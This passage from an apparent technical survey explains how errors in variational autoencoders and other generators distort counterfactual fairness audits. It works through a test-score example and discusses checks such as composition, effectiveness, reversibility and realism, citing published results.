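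Bounds can be much tighter for a group than for an individual. If the two groups have the same distribution of backgrounds, 21% of the disadvantaged group would have passed with A = 0, while only 8% actually did. So at least 13% of the group failed but would have passed with A = 0. This share cannot exceed 21%, because only 21% would have passed with A = 0. The two test-score models give exactly these limits. The auditor can conclude that the pass rule disadvantages between 13% and 21% of the group, but cannot determine whether the applicant with 64 points is one of them.

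## Errors added by approximate inference

A well-trained autoencoder can produce the wrong counterfactual even when the auditor's causal assumptions are all correct. Suppose the decoder models scores as normally distributed with mean 60 − 6a + 8z and standard deviation 6. Since 8² + 6² = 10², the decoder reproduces the real distribution of scores in both groups exactly.

The applicant with A = 1 and 64 points is ten points above her group's average. In the model, part of that gap comes from z and the rest from noise, so the exact posterior for z has a mean of 8 × 10/100 = 0.8. Decoding 0.8 with A = 1 gives 60.4 instead of her actual 64. Decoding it with A = 0 gives 66.4, below the pass mark of 68. Her true counterfactual score is 70, which would pass, so the audit misses the unfairness even though the encoder and decoder are both correct.

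### Shrinkage towards the average

In this model, the decoded counterfactual for someone with A = 1 and score x is

60 + 0.64(x − 54).

It keeps only 64% of the person's distance from her group's average. High scorers come out too low and low scorers too high.

The effect on the audit depends on which group the auditor examines. In the disadvantaged group, 13% of applicants failed but would have passed with A = 0. Using the decoded scores reduces this to 2.5%, because a failing applicant then needs at least 66.5 points for her counterfactual to reach 68. In the other group, 13% passed but would have failed with A = 1, and using the decoded scores raises this to 20%. Shrinkage pulls scores toward the average, which is below the pass mark, so the audit misses some failures due to group membership and reports others that are false.

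Approximate inference can also create the appearance of unfairness where none exists. If A had no effect and the average score were 60 in every group, an applicant who scored 70 would have a decoded counterfactual of 66.4. About 11% of all applicants would appear to pass only because of their group.

Comparing the decoded counterfactual with the decoded original instead of the real record removes these false findings, because both scores shrink equally. But the decoded records are closer to average than those of the real applicants. In the test-score example, the estimated share of each group that would have had a different result is 9% instead of 13%.

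### Whether decoder noise belongs to the person

In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski and colleagues treat the decoder's noise as part of the person's background and keep it fixed. When the noise has the same standard deviation everywhere, their counterfactual is

x′ = x + [μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)],

where μ is the decoder's mean. The applicant's actual score is 3.6 points above its reconstruction. Adding this residual to 66.4 gives the correct 70. Pawlowski and colleagues developed the method for images, where decoding only the mean often gives a blurry picture and drawing new noise gives a grainy one.

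Sanchez-Martin and colleagues instead regard VACA's decoder noise as uncertainty about the model, not as something that happened to the person, because a feature's causes and background term determine it completely in a structural causal model. If the noise is an outside disturbance, such as luck on the day of the test, the auditor redraws it, as *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* does. The applicant's counterfactual score then has a mean of 66.4 and a standard deviation of 7.7, and she has about a 42% chance of passing.

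| How the auditor computes the counterfactual | Applicant with 64 points | Disadvantaged group: failed, would have passed | Other group: passed, would have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded mean | 66.4, fails | 2.5% | 20% |
| Decoded mean plus residual | 70, passes | 13% | 13% |
| Decoded mean plus fresh noise | 42% chance of passing | 16% | 16% |

If a person's luck on the day is kept fixed in the counterfactual, as the test-score example has assumed, the correct shares are 13%. Drawing fresh noise then overstates the number of people affected. It also implies that 2.6% of the disadvantaged group passed but would have failed in the other group, which is impossible under the true model. The gap in pass rates is still correct at 13 percentage points, because the extra changes in the two directions cancel.

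The records are not enough to determine how much of a score is noise. Any decoder whose squared slope on z and squared standard deviation sum to 100 fits these scores equally well and can reach the same ELBO. If the decoder draws fresh noise, the applicant's chance of passing is 100% when the slope is 10 and 21% when it is 0. Users often fix the decoder's standard deviation before training, and that choice can determine the audit's finding.

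*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which concerns models that predict the results of actions, proves that reusing a residual unchanged is exact if and only if the effect of the change does not depend on the disturbance. This condition fails if, for example, background matters half as much in the disadvantaged group, so that scores there are 54 + 5U and the decoder has learned 54 + 4z with a standard deviation of 3. An applicant with 64 points then has U = 2 and a true counterfactual of 80. Her inferred z is 1.6, which decodes to 72.8 with A = 0, and adding the residual of 3.6 gives only 76.4. Pawlowski and colleagues' general formula rescales the residual by the ratio of the decoder's standard deviations for the two groups, which doubles it to 7.2 and gives 80.

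### Posterior collapse and the weight on the prior

A decoder with a slope of zero ignores z. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines posterior collapse as a state where both the exact posterior and the encoder's approximation equal the prior for every record. z then contains no information about the person. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses if and only if every value of z makes the observed data equally probable.

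With only one feature, collapse does not lower the ELBO, because a normal distribution around each group's average already describes the scores. When a record has several features, z is more useful to the decoder because it can account for correlations between them, such as the tendency of people with high grades to also have high scores. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves for linear conditional autoencoders that correlation between the input and the output contributes to collapse. Collapse may therefore be more likely when the sensitive attribute, or anything else the auditor gives to both networks, predicts the features well.

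After a complete collapse, every member of the disadvantaged group has a decoded counterfactual score of 60, so the audit finds nobody who would have passed. Everyone in the other group gets 54, so all 21% who passed appear to have done so because of their group. Adding back the residual corrects this simple case (64 + 60 − 54 = 70), but it cannot restore an effect of A that varies with a person's code.

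Shrinkage depends strongly on the weight, usually written β, on the ELBO's penalty for departing from the prior. If the decoder's standard deviation is fixed at 6, the slope that maximizes the weighted objective is the square root of 100 − 36β. The applicant's decoded counterfactual is 66.4 with a weight of 1 and 62.8 with a weight of 2. At weights above about 2.8, the slope is zero and the model collapses. With a weight of 0.5, the counterfactual passes at 68.2, but new scores generated by that model would have a standard deviation of 10.9 instead of 10.

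In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this weight using real tabular data. They trained each model three times with ten latent variables. The latent effect in the table is the average change in the decoder's output when one latent variable moves across its usual range.

| Data | Reconstruction error, β = 1 | Reconstruction error, β = 4 | Latent effect, β = 1 | Latent effect, β = 4 |
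|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.477 | 0.951 | 0.078 | 0.0003 |
| Credit default | 0.246 | 0.523 | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 | 0.791 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 | 0.867 | 0.173 | 0.056 |
| Images of simple shapes | 0.246 | 0.260 | 0.168 | 0.133 |

On Adult, the latent effect fell about 260-fold, so changing the code made almost no difference to the decoded record. The same weight did little harm on the images, so a setting recommended for images may ruin a generator of personal records. Roy and colleagues' autoencoders did not take a sensitive attribute, A, as a separate input. In a conditional version, the decoder could still use A after a collapse, and the altered records would show average differences between groups but retain almost no information about the individual.

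### Errors in the encoder

So far the encoder has returned the exact posterior, but a real encoder usually does not. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) divides the resulting loss in the ELBO into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the encoder can only produce distributions of a certain shape, such as normal distributions, and the true posterior may have a different shape. The amortization gap arises because one network infers the distributions for all records, instead of each distribution being optimized separately. According to *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018), earlier studies found that the total loss was not negligible and attributed most of it to amortization.

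An auditor can reduce the amortization gap by starting from the encoder's output and adjusting the mean and standard deviation separately for each person until the ELBO stops rising. This takes longer than a single pass through the encoder, but an audit rarely needs instant results. Using a larger encoder may not help, since *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues that too flexible an encoder overfits the training records and performs worse on new people.

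Suppose the encoder returns 0.6 for the applicant instead of 0.8. The decoded counterfactual falls from 66.4 to 64.8, adding to the shrinkage. Her residual grows from 3.6 to 5.2, so adding it back still gives 70. These changes cancel only if A has the same effect at every value of z. Because such estimation errors are unavoidable in practice, *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* acknowledges that generated counterfactuals cannot be guaranteed to agree with the causal graph.

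Wu, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Causal Round Trip*, separate two sources of counterfactual error. Their bound, derived for diffusion models, is

average squared error ≤ 2R + 2L²V.

R is the average squared error when the model encodes and decodes the true counterfactual record. V is the average squared distance between the codes for the actual record and the true counterfactual, two codes that should be identical. L is an upper limit on how much the decoder can magnify a difference between codes. In the test-score example, scores of 64 with A = 1 and 70 with A = 0 both have a code of 0.8, so V is zero and the error of 3.6 points is entirely a reconstruction error. A leaky generator that copies every score reconstructs both records perfectly but gives them different codes.

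Random errors in the latent code increase measured unfairness if the auditor averages the absolute differences between predictions, because errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

*CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several generators on seven simulated datasets of 2,000 observed records each, and found that a variational method called VCI both made unnecessary changes to outcomes and missed necessary ones. In two datasets, the altered variable had no effect on the outcome, so copying the original outcome would have given an error of zero. VCI's errors were 0.34 and 0.28. In the other five, the outcome should have changed, but VCI's error was at most 0.06 lower than that of copying the original in four of them and higher in the fifth. An audit with such a generator could report an effect of A where there is none and miss much of a real one. The researchers gave none of the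 methods the causal graph, so approximate inference may not account for all of the error.

### Categories have no residual to add back

An auditor can add 3.6 points to a score, but cannot add the difference between an observed category and a predicted probability to an occupation. Suppose the man is in fact a manager, and changing his sex lowers his probability of being one from 0.60 to 0.51. To keep his background fixed, the auditor needs a rule linking a person's category under one value of A to their category under another.

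Oberst and Sontag proposed such a rule in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019). The rule adds a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each category's probability, then assigns the person to the category with the highest total. To generate a counterfactual, the auditor draws random numbers consistent with the person's actual category, then reuses them with the altered probabilities. If the only categories are manager and non-manager, the man stops being a manager 15% of the time (0.09/0.60), compared with 49% under fresh draws, and no non-manager with the same code becomes a manager.

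The rule has a property called counterfactual stability, which means that a person moves to a new category only if that category's probability has risen relative to that of the original. The data do not require this property, though it seems reasonable. Given the man's code, the two probabilities are compatible with any chance of losing the manager's job between 15% and 82%. Fresh draws will therefore overstate the effect of A if the stable rule is true, and the stable rule will understate it if people's categories are less closely linked.

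*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Johnson et al., 2021) introduces a family of alternative rules, trained to reduce the variance of estimated effects. This makes the estimates more stable, but it gives an auditor no evidence that the chosen rule describes how people get their jobs.

More data does not correct a wrong rule. *TACC* (2026) tested this in simulations with ten random repetitions, using models based on Gaussian processes, a method for learning smooth functions. As the training set grew, the fit improved but the counterfactual error settled at a fixed level. The ratio of that error to the error in predicting an intervention's effect on the population rose from 1.8 to 3.7 in one simulation and from 3.1 to 10.2 in another. With the correct rule, the ratio stayed near 1.

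Causal normalizing flows invert continuous features exactly, but their counterfactuals still contain errors. In *CausalProfiler* (2025) simulations with binary variables, the flow's mean counterfactual error was 0.52 in one setting and 0.43 in another, compared with 0.20 and 0.19 for a diffusion model.

### Small groups and sparse regions

If the training data contain only 25 people from the disadvantaged group and thousands from the other, the estimated effect of group membership has a standard error of about two points. In about one in six such datasets, the estimate falls below four points, and the applicant's counterfactual stays under 68 even with her residual added back. The estimated share of her group who failed but would have passed is 8% if the estimated effect is four points and 19% if it is eight. Sampling error can push the estimate either way, but methods that discourage a network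 from fitting small patterns tend to pull the estimated effect of belonging to a small group towards zero.

A group that is large enough overall can still have too few people in some part of the latent space. In a group of 50, only about one person has a background more than two standard deviations above average. When the auditor changes A for high scorers from the larger group, the decoder generates records from combinations of code and group that were almost absent from training. Leakage makes this worse by moving the groups' codes further apart.

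The direction of the error depends on how the decoder extrapolates. The audit understates the effect of A if the decoder reproduces the larger group's pattern, and overstates it if the decoder's output varies widely outside the data. Roy and colleagues warn that moving a latent variable far beyond its usual values can cause large changes that are artefacts of extrapolation.

An average error over all records can hide these failures. *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026) therefore divides a variable's range into intervals and calculates the model's error separately in each, so that intervals with few records count as much as those with many.

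### Whether more data removes the errors

In *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, Rissanen and Marttinen tested whether CEVAE's estimates approach the truth as the dataset grows. CEVAE infers a hidden confounder from proxies and estimates average effects, so their results are only indirect evidence about individual counterfactuals. But most of their data followed the causal graph that CEVAE assumes, so the study is a good test of what can go wrong when the graph is right.

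The basic simulations used ten generated datasets at each sample size and trained CEVAE once on each. The standard version of the model had ten latent variables and three-layer networks. The simulations measured the distance between the estimated and true distributions of the outcome under each treatment, and compared CEVAE with formulas proved to be correct for these data.

When every relationship was linear and every variable normal, CEVAE approached the right answer. When every variable was binary, its estimates were reasonable but stopped improving before they reached the right answer, while the formula's estimates kept improving. CEVAE had assumed a normal confounder, but the real one was binary. Giving it a binary latent variable fixed the error on the main binary dataset, but on some others training converged to a poor solution.

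Rissanen and Marttinen then added a near-copy of each proxy to the linear data. The reconstruction term counted the same information twice, so CEVAE learned to reproduce the proxies without representing the hidden confounder. With 20,000 records, halving the weight on the proxies restored the correct effect estimate, but lowering the weight further made the estimate wrong again. They also proved that with exact copies, the ELBO can rise without limit while the estimate converges to the wrong value. Personal records often contain near-duplicates, such as years of education and highest qualification.

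The right number of latent variables also depended on the data. When the proxies contained a lot of irrelevant noise, a model with one latent variable used it to represent the noise and misestimated the causal effect, while a model with two estimated it correctly. On the original linear data, extra latent variables could cause errors, but posterior collapse usually prevented this by leaving them unused. When Rissanen and Marttinen discouraged collapse in a linear model with ten latent variables, twenty training runs gave scattered, incorrect estimates, even though their final losses were indistinguishable from that of a correct model with one latent variable.

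The last experiment used records of American twins, with birth weight as the treatment and death within a year as the outcome. The true death rates were 18.9% for the lighter twin and 16.4% for the heavier. Ten training runs on the same 10,000 records produced different estimates, and so did ten runs on 50,000. Choosing the run with the lowest loss did not help, because some runs with slightly lower losses produced worse estimates than many runs with higher losses.

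## How generated counterfactuals are checked

Auditors have to check the altered records directly, because a low training loss does not show that a generator's counterfactuals are right. With simulated data, they can compare each altered record with the true counterfactual. With real data, they can only compare it with the original record and real members of the other group, and check for some general properties that every counterfactual should have.

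### Simulations with known answers

No real dataset contains people's counterfactuals, but a simulation can. Researchers call the data semi-synthetic when they base the simulation partly on real records. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a causal graph and equations, for example by fitting them to real data.
2. Draw background values U for each simulated person and compute the person's record.
3. Change A, keep U, and compute the true counterfactual.
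4. Train the generator on the ordinary records alone.
5. Compare the generator's counterfactuals with the true ones.

Majumdar's comparison of the conditional autoencoder with FlipTest used this method and averaged the errors in the features. But the average error can be small even when the counterfactuals lead to many wrong decisions. Suppose a generator adds three points to scores in the disadvantaged group instead of six. Its error is less than a third of a standard deviation, yet an audit using it would find that 5.5% of the group failed but would have passed in the other group, when the true share is 13%. An auditor should therefore also run the audited model on both sets of counterfactuals and count how often the decisions agree.

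Another option is to plant a known bias in the audited model and see whether the counterfactuals reveal it. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, using classifiers that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained ten classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam, then generated each image as if the beam had come from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no planted correlation to 47% with the strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem. Because 11% of predictions changed even with no planted correlation, an audit would still have reported some bias in that case. Those changes may come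 from errors in the generated images or from a real dependence on the beam's direction.

How well a generator's success in a simulation transfers to real people depends on the equations behind the simulation. The two test-score models, for example, produce data with the same distribution, but the first changes the applicant's 64 to 70 and the second changes it to 50. A generator that preserves everyone's rank makes no error on data simulated from the first model, but its average error on data from the second is 16 points. The simulation therefore tests whether the generator's built-in assumptions match the equations the researcher chose.

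Some simulations are also too easy. One dataset in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) consists of computer-drawn shapes, with six labelled attributes, such as colour and orientation, that determine the whole image. Because there is no hidden background to infer, a generator can produce the right counterfactual without using the original image. Success on such data is weak evidence that a generator will work on personal records, where inferring the hidden background (abduction) is the hard part.

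Simulations are more informative when they break the generator's assumptions. In the ellipse task, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a background distribution with several peaks instead of the original one, and their method's error rose from 0.76% to 2.0%. *Causal-Adapter* (2026), which adds a causal graph to an image generator, includes a test with a wrong graph. The images show a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow. When the light moved, the error in the shadow's length was 0.051 with the right graph, 0.104 with the wrong one and 0.235 with none. The error in the shadow's position was 0.033 with either graph. Averaging over all features would have partly hidden the increase in the length error, so auditors should check each feature separately.

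### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Monteiro and colleagues also proposed three measurements that can be made without true counterfactuals. They are based on theorems by Galles and Pearl and by Halpern, which show that three properties hold in every structural causal model and together characterize its counterfactuals. CF(x, a, a′) denotes the record that the generator produces from a record x with attribute a when the auditor sets the attribute to a′, and d denotes a distance.

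**Composition** means that setting A to the value it already has changes nothing. The error is

d(x, CF(x, a, a)).

The earlier decoder that shrinks scores towards the average turns the applicant's 64 into 60.4, an error of 3.6 points. The fault is easier to see when the step is repeated, because after ten rounds her score is 54.1, almost exactly her group's average. Monteiro and colleagues saw the same drift on images of coloured digits. An autoencoder's error rose from 6.0 after one round to 17.4 after ten, close to the 19.0 of a version that ignored the original image and drew its code at random.

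The composition test never changes A, so it cannot show whether the generator has learned the effect of A. A generator that adds the decoder's residual back passes automatically, however bad its latent code is. If the auditor redraws the applicant's luck on the day, her score should change even when her group does not, so failing the test would not mean the generator is wrong. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition for a similar reason, calling it ill-defined for image generators that amplify the requested attribute.

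**Effectiveness** means that the altered record shows the new attribute. A second model, P, reads the attribute from the record, and the error is

d(P(CF(x, a, a′)), a′).

For a photograph, P is a classifier. In a table, P has to predict A from the other features, because the auditor set the value in A's own column. Its accuracy should match its accuracy on real records, not reach 100%. With groups of equal size, the best guess from a test score is that anyone above 57 belongs to the group with A = 0. This guess is right for 62% of real applicants, and it should also be right for 62% of applicants correctly changed from A = 1 to A = 0. With the leaky generator, which copies every score, it is right for 38%. A rate of 90% would mean that the generator exaggerates the difference between the groups.

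De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use real images as the reference in this way. On a set of chest X-rays, a classifier identified patients' race with an AUC of 95.3%. After they used their flow to change race in the images, the AUC differed from this by 0.05 percentage points. The difference was 36.9 points for an earlier hierarchical autoencoder, which has several layers of latent variables, and 8.6 points after that autoencoder was trained further.

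**Reversibility** means that changing A and then changing it back restores the original:

d(x, CF(CF(x, a, a′), a′, a)).

The reversibility axiom rules out multiple solutions caused by feedback loops, and it follows from the composition axiom when the graph has no loops (*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, 2023). The reversibility measurement is stricter because it requires a one-to-one correspondence between originals and counterfactuals. Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) left it out of their comparison in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* because some changes cannot be undone.

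With categorical variables, a generator can fail the test even if its rule is exactly right. In the earlier example of Oberst and Sontag's rule, a male manager whose sex is changed loses the job in 15% of draws. If the auditor then encodes the record of a woman who lost the job this way and changes her sex back, she becomes a manager in only 18% of draws, because most people with her record would not have been managers as men either.

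Numerical settings can also change which method looks better. On the X-rays, the reversibility error of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' flow was 20.6 when the program computed each change in 50 steps, 1.2 with 250 steps and 0.5 when the program set the steps automatically. The hierarchical autoencoder's error was 2.9.

### Why the three scores have to be read together

Monteiro and colleagues included two deliberately useless generators in their test on coloured digits. The table shows the results when the digit changes. Lower scores are better for composition and reversibility.

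| Generator | Composition | Shows the new digit | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the original image | 0.0 | 10.5% | 0.0 |
| Autoencoder that ignores the original | 19.0 | 97.1% | 19.0 |
| Ordinary conditional autoencoder | 6.0 | 98.7% | 7.7 |
| Adversarial network | 4.9 | 94.3% | 9.2 |

A generator that returns the original sample unchanged gets a perfect score on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the measures can't be used to pick the best generator unless one scores best on all three.

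Usually no model does best on every measure, because improving one tends to worsen another. In one experiment, Monteiro and colleagues changed whether people in photographs were smiling, using a hierarchical autoencoder with 42 latent variables. When they inferred all 42 from the original photograph, the composition error was 3.7 and a classifier found the requested expression with an F1 score of 0.85. When they inferred only eight, the F1 score rose to 0.93, but the composition error rose to 20.9.

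A model can also score well on composition and reversibility while producing badly wrong counterfactuals. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured both properties on the ellipse task, where the angle plays the role of A and the true counterfactuals are known.

| Version of the generator | Composition | Reversibility | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background independent of the angle | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
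| Background depends on the angle | 0.06 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Random noise added during abduction | 2.95 | 4.17 | 3.1% |
| Requested angle amplified | 0.03 | 2.60 | 9.8% |

The second version scores far better than the third on both properties, but its counterfactual error is 15 times as large. It maps records back and forth consistently but matches them to the wrong counterparts. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the soundness measures are not evidence of causal validity, and their results support this.

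### Classifiers as judges

Xing and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes changes to the patient's sex, which matter most for a fairness audit. They made these changes in chest X-rays with four generators, including their own, RadCF, which applies a flow to compressed images. The scores in the first three columns come from classifiers. In the remaining columns, lower is better, and realism measures how far the generated images as a set differ from real ones.

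| Generator | Shows the new sex | Keeps effusion status | Age error | Composition | Reversibility | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 98.1% | 66.5% | 9.4 years | 0.045 | 0.135 | 5.44 |
| Diffusion model | 74.3% | 85.4% | 6.2 years | 0.032 | 0.072 | 1.71 |
| Flow on full images | 81.8% | 88.7% | 6.0 years | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.92 |
| RadCF | 96.4% | 80.7% | 5.7 years | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.48 |

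The hierarchical autoencoder changed sex most reliably, but in a third of its images the classifier's prediction for effusion did not match the patient's record. An auditor who used these images to test a diagnostic model for sex bias could mistake the effects of altered effusion for unequal treatment. Even with RadCF, the prediction and the record differed in 19% of images. Some of these mismatches are the classifier's own errors, so the auditor would need to measure its error rate on unaltered images.

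A classifier can also learn the wrong cue. If women in a dataset more often had their X-rays taken lying down, a classifier might infer sex partly from the patient's position, and a generator that changed only the position could pass the check. Monteiro and colleagues measured this kind of problem using images of digits whose colour depended strongly on the digit. On unbiased test images, a classifier trained on these data identified 90.7% of digits correctly, while one trained on unbiased data identified 99.2%. Resampling the training data to make colour and digit independent raised accuracy to 96.7%. The biased classifiers ranked the generators in nearly the same order as the unbiased ones. That is enough for choosing a generator, but an audit also needs the size of the effect, which a biased classifier can get wrong.

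A classifier is even less reliable as a check if the generator was trained to satisfy it. Melistas and colleagues found that the hierarchical autoencoder ignored the requested attributes on CelebA faces, so they trained it further, using classifiers to reward images with those attributes. It then scored well on effectiveness, but *Causal-Adapter* reports that its images contain artefacts reflecting the classifiers' biases.

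*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a pattern with no visible meaning fools every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern would pass tests based on those classifiers. If it also changed the audited model's decision, the auditor would report discrimination based on a meaningless pattern. Using a judge trained on separate data reduces this risk, as does looking at the images.

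### Realism and distance

Realism measures compare the set of generated records with the set of real ones. For images, the usual choice is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two sets. For tabular data, auditors can use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or compare averages, spreads and correlations.

These measures do not test whether an altered record belongs to the right person. In Melistas and colleagues' tests on CelebA, with a graph linking age, gender, beard and baldness, an adversarial network had a better FID than the hierarchical autoencoder (27.9 against 35.7). It was much worse at composition (0.276 against 0.122) because it changed people's faces and backgrounds. Greater realism also does not guarantee that a generator is better at making the requested change. *Causal-Adapter* later reduced the FID to 8.2 and the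 composition error to 0.017, but it scored slightly lower than the hierarchical autoencoder when changing baldness (F1 of 58.8 against 61.1).

In the test-score example, comparing distributions catches leakage. Scores generated by changing A from 1 to 0 should average 60, like those of real applicants with A = 0, but the copying generator's scores average 54. With 200 records in each set, the standard error of the difference is one point, so even a partial leak that leaves the average at 57 would be detectable. The spread also matters, because the shrinking decoder's decoded means average 60, as they should, but have a standard deviation of 6.4 instead of 10.

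However, a correct generator can fail this comparison if the groups differ for reasons that A did not cause. In the earlier pay example, people with A = 1 are younger on average, but A affects neither age nor pay. Correct counterfactuals therefore leave both unchanged and should not match the other group overall. The auditor should instead compare people of the same age. This comparison also detects a generator that restores a person's age but leaves the pay too high.

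Rules found in the data, like those Dahal and Kacker used to evaluate TabChange, catch impossible combinations such as a female husband. They cannot be used to choose between scores of 50, 64 and 70, because all three are ordinary.

Scoring counterfactuals by their distance from the original record can favour a generator that leaves out necessary changes, as TabChange's scores showed. In the test-score example, the copying generator has a distance of zero, the first model six points and the second an average of 16.7. The first model scores better than the second only because smaller changes count as better, which assumes that people would change little. If an effect reversed between groups, as it might in interview ratings, distance would favour the wrong answer. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* also criticises distance, because many small changes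 spread over an image score well but give the user no information.

Counterfactual latent divergence (CLD) measures how well a counterfactual balances closeness to the original against the need for change. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes it as a comparison of latent distributions that combines a term keeping the counterfactual near the original with one pushing it away. CLD scores can be hard to interpret. On the CelebA faces, four generators scored between 0.299 and 0.310. A plain autoencoder scored best, though its images were the least realistic of the four (FID 59.4), and *Causal-Adapter* scored worst, though its images were the most realistic.

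### Unaffected features and the latent code

Auditors can check whether features that A does not influence stay the same. Monteiro and colleagues did so by changing the digit and measuring the change in colour. One autoencoder's colour error was 1.5% when the training data had independent colours and 14.2% when each digit had its own narrow range of colours. Resampling reduced the error only to 7.5%, because many combinations of digit and colour never occurred in the data. When 1% of the training digits had random colours, the error was 3.9% without resampling and 3.1% with it. So if a dataset includes a few people with unusual combinations of race and age, they can help a generator separate the two.

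This check relies on the auditor's list of unaffected features. If the list wrongly includes the test score, the copying generator passes and the correct one fails.

To check the latent code Z, the auditor trains a new classifier to predict A from it. When the groups are the same size, the best classifier predicts A correctly from the copying generator's codes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The auditor should try several kinds of classifier, since the generator may have learned to produce codes that defeat the kind it was trained against.

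Human reviewers can spot implausible records that no automatic rule covers. Showing them each original record with its counterfactual is more useful than showing them single records, because a score of 50 on its own looks as natural as one of 70. Under the second test-score model, 64 becomes 50 and 44 becomes 70. A reviewer who sees both pairs will notice that the stronger applicant has become the weaker one, and can judge whether that reversal makes sense for a written test.

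### The two test-score models under every check

The table applies the checks to the disadvantaged group, changing A from 1 to 0. Both models use exact abduction.

| Check | First model (64 becomes 70) | Second model (64 becomes 50) | Copying generator (64 stays 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered scores that indicate A = 0 (real rate 62%) | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| Reversibility error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
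| Average altered score (real average 60) | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Accuracy of predicting A from the code | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| Average distance from the original | 6 | 16.7 | 0 |

If the first model is true, the second gives the wrong counterfactual for almost everyone, yet it passes the tests for composition, effectiveness and reversibility. For example, changing the applicant's group changes her value from 64 to 50, and changing the group back restores 64. The second model passes because it is a valid structural causal model, and the theorems behind the three properties hold for every such model. Passing the tests therefore shows that a generator behaves like some causal model, but not that this model produced the data.

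Hidden confounding is just as hard to detect. Suppose group membership has no effect on scores, and the whole six-point gap comes from background differences that group membership did not cause. The copying generator is correct in this case, but it fails the checks on effectiveness, average score and latent code. The first model passes all three, even though its counterfactuals show a six-point effect that does not exist.

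| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with known answers | Any error in the simulated counterfactuals | Ways in which real people differ from the simulation |
| Composition | Shrinkage and lost personal detail | Every error in the effect of A |
| Effectiveness | A generator that ignores A or exaggerates its effect | Counterfactuals matched to the wrong people, and faults the classifier shares |
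| Reversibility | Information lost when A changes | Copying, and consistent but wrong matching |
| Agreement with the other group | An average effect or spread that does not fit the data | Wrong matching, and group differences that A did not cause |
| Rules found in the data | Impossible combinations | Plausible but wrong values |
| Distance from the original | Needless changes | Necessary changes left out |
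| Unaffected features | Changes to features such as age | Features the auditor has put on the wrong list |
| Predicting A from Z | Leakage, if backgrounds are equal | Reversed or rotated codes |
| Human review | Implausible records and implausible patterns across pairs | Errors that look reasonable |

No check on the observed data can detect a wrong matching that fits as well as the right one, or separate the effect of A from that of an unrecorded difference in background. To rule out these errors, the auditor needs evidence from outside the records, such as knowledge of how the school sets and marks its test or how applicants came to be in the data.

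## Running an audit and reading its result

An auditor needs this outside knowledge before training anything, because it determines which generator to build. The audit itself has five steps:

1. Write down the causal assumptions: which features A influences, whether the groups have equal backgrounds, and whether a person's luck stays the same when A changes.
2. Split the records at random and train the generator on one part.
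3. Infer a latent code for each person in the other part. Decode it with the original value of A to get a reconstruction, and with the changed value to get the altered record.
4. Run the audited model on the original record, the reconstruction and the altered record.
5. Aggregate the differences, separately for each group.

Writing down the causal assumptions before the audit stops the auditor from trying several causal graphs and keeping the one with the most convenient result. The generator's training data needs to be separate from the audit sample because a flexible network can memorize its training records and then reconstruct them better than records of new people. Where possible, the audit sample should also exclude the audited model's training records, since the model may treat those people differently from new applicants.

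### Decision changes and score differences

Write x̂ for a person's reconstruction, x′ for the altered record, and s for the audited model's score before it applies a threshold. The two basic measures are

decision-change rate = share of people for whom Ŷ(x′) ≠ Ŷ(x̂),

mean score difference = average of s(x′) − s(x̂).

A positive mean score difference means that the model scores people higher on average after the change in A. The auditor should calculate it separately for each starting group, because changing A from 1 to 0 may raise scores while the reverse change lowers them, and a pooled average would hide both effects. The auditor should also report how many decisions change in each direction. If 12% of a group would gain a pass and 10% would lose one, 22% of decisions change, but the pass rate rises by only two percentage points.

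The comparison uses the reconstruction instead of the original because decoding can change a decision even when A stays the same. The table shows six applicants from the disadvantaged group in the test-score example, where the pass mark is 68. The generator is the earlier decoder that keeps only 64% of each person's distance from the group average.

| Original score | Reconstruction (A = 1) | Altered record (A = 0) | True counterfactual |
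|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 56 |
| 58 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 64 |
| 64 | 60.4 | 66.4 | 70, pass |
| 67 | 62.3 | 68.3, pass | 73, pass |
| 70, pass | 64.2 | 70.2, pass | 76, pass |
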